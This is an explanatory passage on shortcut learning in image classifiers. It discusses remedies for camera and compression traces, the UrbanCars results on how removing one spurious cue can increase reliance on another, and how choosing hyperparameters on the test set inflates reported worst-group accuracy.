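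The second remedy adds one linear layer to the end of a finished network. The researchers trained it by repeating a pair of steps ten times. In the first step, a classifier learns to predict from the layer's output how a picture was compressed. In the second, the layer learns to make that prediction as uninformative as possible, while keeping its output close to the original features and pushing apart the outputs for pictures with the same compression setting. The researchers can create the compression labels by recompressing pictures, so nobody has to label them by hand.

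| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Compression predicted | Aperture predicted | Interference from compression | Interference from camera type | Content recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 37.3% | 11.9% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| With the three alterations | 30.7% | 11.1% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| With the linear layer | 31.2% | 11.4% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
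| With both | 24.7% | 10.5% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

The linear layer was trained only on compression, but it also reduced interference from camera type. Aperture remained almost as predictable as before. Each remedy lowered recognition by about a point in these trials, though in the larger published encoders the linear layer left it unchanged or slightly better.

If the network had relied on camera traces, removing them should help most on shifted tests. With the three alterations, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C (digitally damaged photographs), from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. The gains on the last two may have a simpler cause, because a network trained on greyscale pictures is better prepared for pencil sketches whether or not it used camera traces.

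The linear layer's results are better evidence, because the layer never trained on greyscale pictures. It helped in many cases, most of all with the encoders that had been most sensitive to processing and camera traces, but it sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. One would expect this pattern if the traces had been doing harm. However, ImageNet-C includes compression damage, so that test is not entirely independent of the remedy.

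This evidence does not establish that random blur would remove a background-blur shortcut. Random blur softens the whole picture, including the fox. Training on softened landscapes gives a network examples of smooth backgrounds without an animal, but the network can still learn to use a sharp patch within a smooth background as its cue.

### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that remedies for one shortcut often increased reliance on another. Stojnić and colleagues write that their own results contradict this finding.

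Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, in which a network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car stands on a background with a second object beside it, for example an alley and a fire hydrant, or a forest road and a cow. The background matches the car in 95% of the training pictures, and so does the object. Both conflict with the car in only one picture in 400. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a test that has the same mix as the training set:

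| Training on UrbanCars | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When group DRO was given labels only for the background, the accuracy loss from a misleading background shrank, but the accuracy loss from a misleading object more than doubled. The reverse happened when it was given labels only for the object.

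Methods that use a network's early mistakes to guess which pictures are exceptions had the same difficulty. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the pictures the first got wrong. After one pass through UrbanCars, the first network relied mostly on the background, so its mistakes identified pictures with misleading backgrounds. The second network then became more vulnerable to misleading objects (13.3 points). After two passes, the first network relied more on the object, and the second became more vulnerable to misleading backgrounds (23.3 points).

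Some of the smaller effects are weak evidence. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the test set has 500 pictures, so each single-cue loss is measured on about 125 of them, and one picture changes the loss by 0.8 points. The increase from 11.2 to 12.1 points with one general-purpose alteration may therefore come from a single picture. The increase to 26.9 points is far too large to explain that way.

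Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training with altered backgrounds reduced reliance on backgrounds, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of three of the 50 carton test pictures.

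Alavi's explanation does not require the second shortcut to get stronger. In a simple linear model, each cue adds to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts when it conflicts. Suppose the animal contributes 1, background blur 1.5 and green vegetation 1. A fox in grass with a sharp background scores 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the classifier identifies it correctly because the score is positive. If a remedy removes the vegetation cue, the score becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier misses the fox. Its weight on blur is unchanged, but the vegetation no longer offsets the misleading blur.

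The same arithmetic explains why the worst group can improve at the same time. The score for a fox on a sharp street, with neither blur nor vegetation, rises from 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 to −0.5. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for other groups. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this, since the loss when both cues conflict fell in every row of the table. Alavi's results on bird pictures with watermarks are too. Teaching the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy on pictures with misleading watermarks from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Treating both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

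The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they examined different kinds of cue. Compression, resizing and camera type leave faint pixel-level traces, and a network that learns to ignore such traces loses several cues at once. A landscape and a cow, as cues, share no comparable signal. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy when a cue conflicts with the label, whereas Stojnić and colleagues measured how well the features reveal a property and how much that property interferes with finding similar pictures. The correlations were planted at 95% in UrbanCars and occurred naturally in ImageNet, but on ImageNet Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, while the three alterations Stojnić and colleagues tested acted on the whole network. Stojnić and colleagues did not check whether their remedies increased reliance on landscapes or watermarks, so their result does not rule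 out the effect that Li and colleagues found.

Background blur could behave either way, because it is a loss of fine detail, like heavy compression, but also depends on where the subject is, like a landscape. A developer who removes it should therefore test the classifier's reliance on other cues, such as vegetation, animal size and compression, before and after. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises most trials for confirming only that a model avoids a particular known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features. For example, a classifier could pass every test for blur because it now relies on grass instead.

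Li and colleagues' own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a small classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars it reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but the developer must know every kind of cue in advance.

### Choosing a remedy without spoiling the test

Most remedies have settings to tune, such as the strength of weight decay or the number of training steps, and these can affect results as much as the choice of remedy. Group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds when Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. It scored 86.3% in Alavi's trial, which used the same fixed schedule for every method, and 82.2% when Roder and Schweighofer chose the stopping point by ordinary validation accuracy. The trials differ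 in other ways, but this 9-point range is larger than the gaps between most of the leading remedies.

Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for choosing a model and less for training it. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods use these labels for tuning, even those that do not use them in training. A remedy that supposedly requires no knowledge of the cue may therefore depend on validation photographs labelled by someone who knew it.

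It is tempting to skip the validation set and pick whichever remedy does best on the final test. Suppose a developer tries 20 remedies, all with a true worst-group accuracy of 80%, and the worst group has 100 test photographs. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

or 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 87.5%, so the winner appears to have gained 7.5 points although no remedy is better than any other. The inflation is smaller when the same difficult photographs defeat all the remedies, but it doesn't disappear.

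Recht and colleagues found little sign of overfitting to the ImageNet test pictures after years of reuse, but their results were averages over tens of thousands of photographs, and the group on which a classifier does worst is usually much smaller. For a trial on background blur, the developer could divide the photographs that break the correlation into three parts, one for training, one for tuning and one for a single test after choosing the remedy. The test photographs should come from photographers who supplied none of the others, because otherwise the remedy may work only on pictures taken the way those photographers take them.
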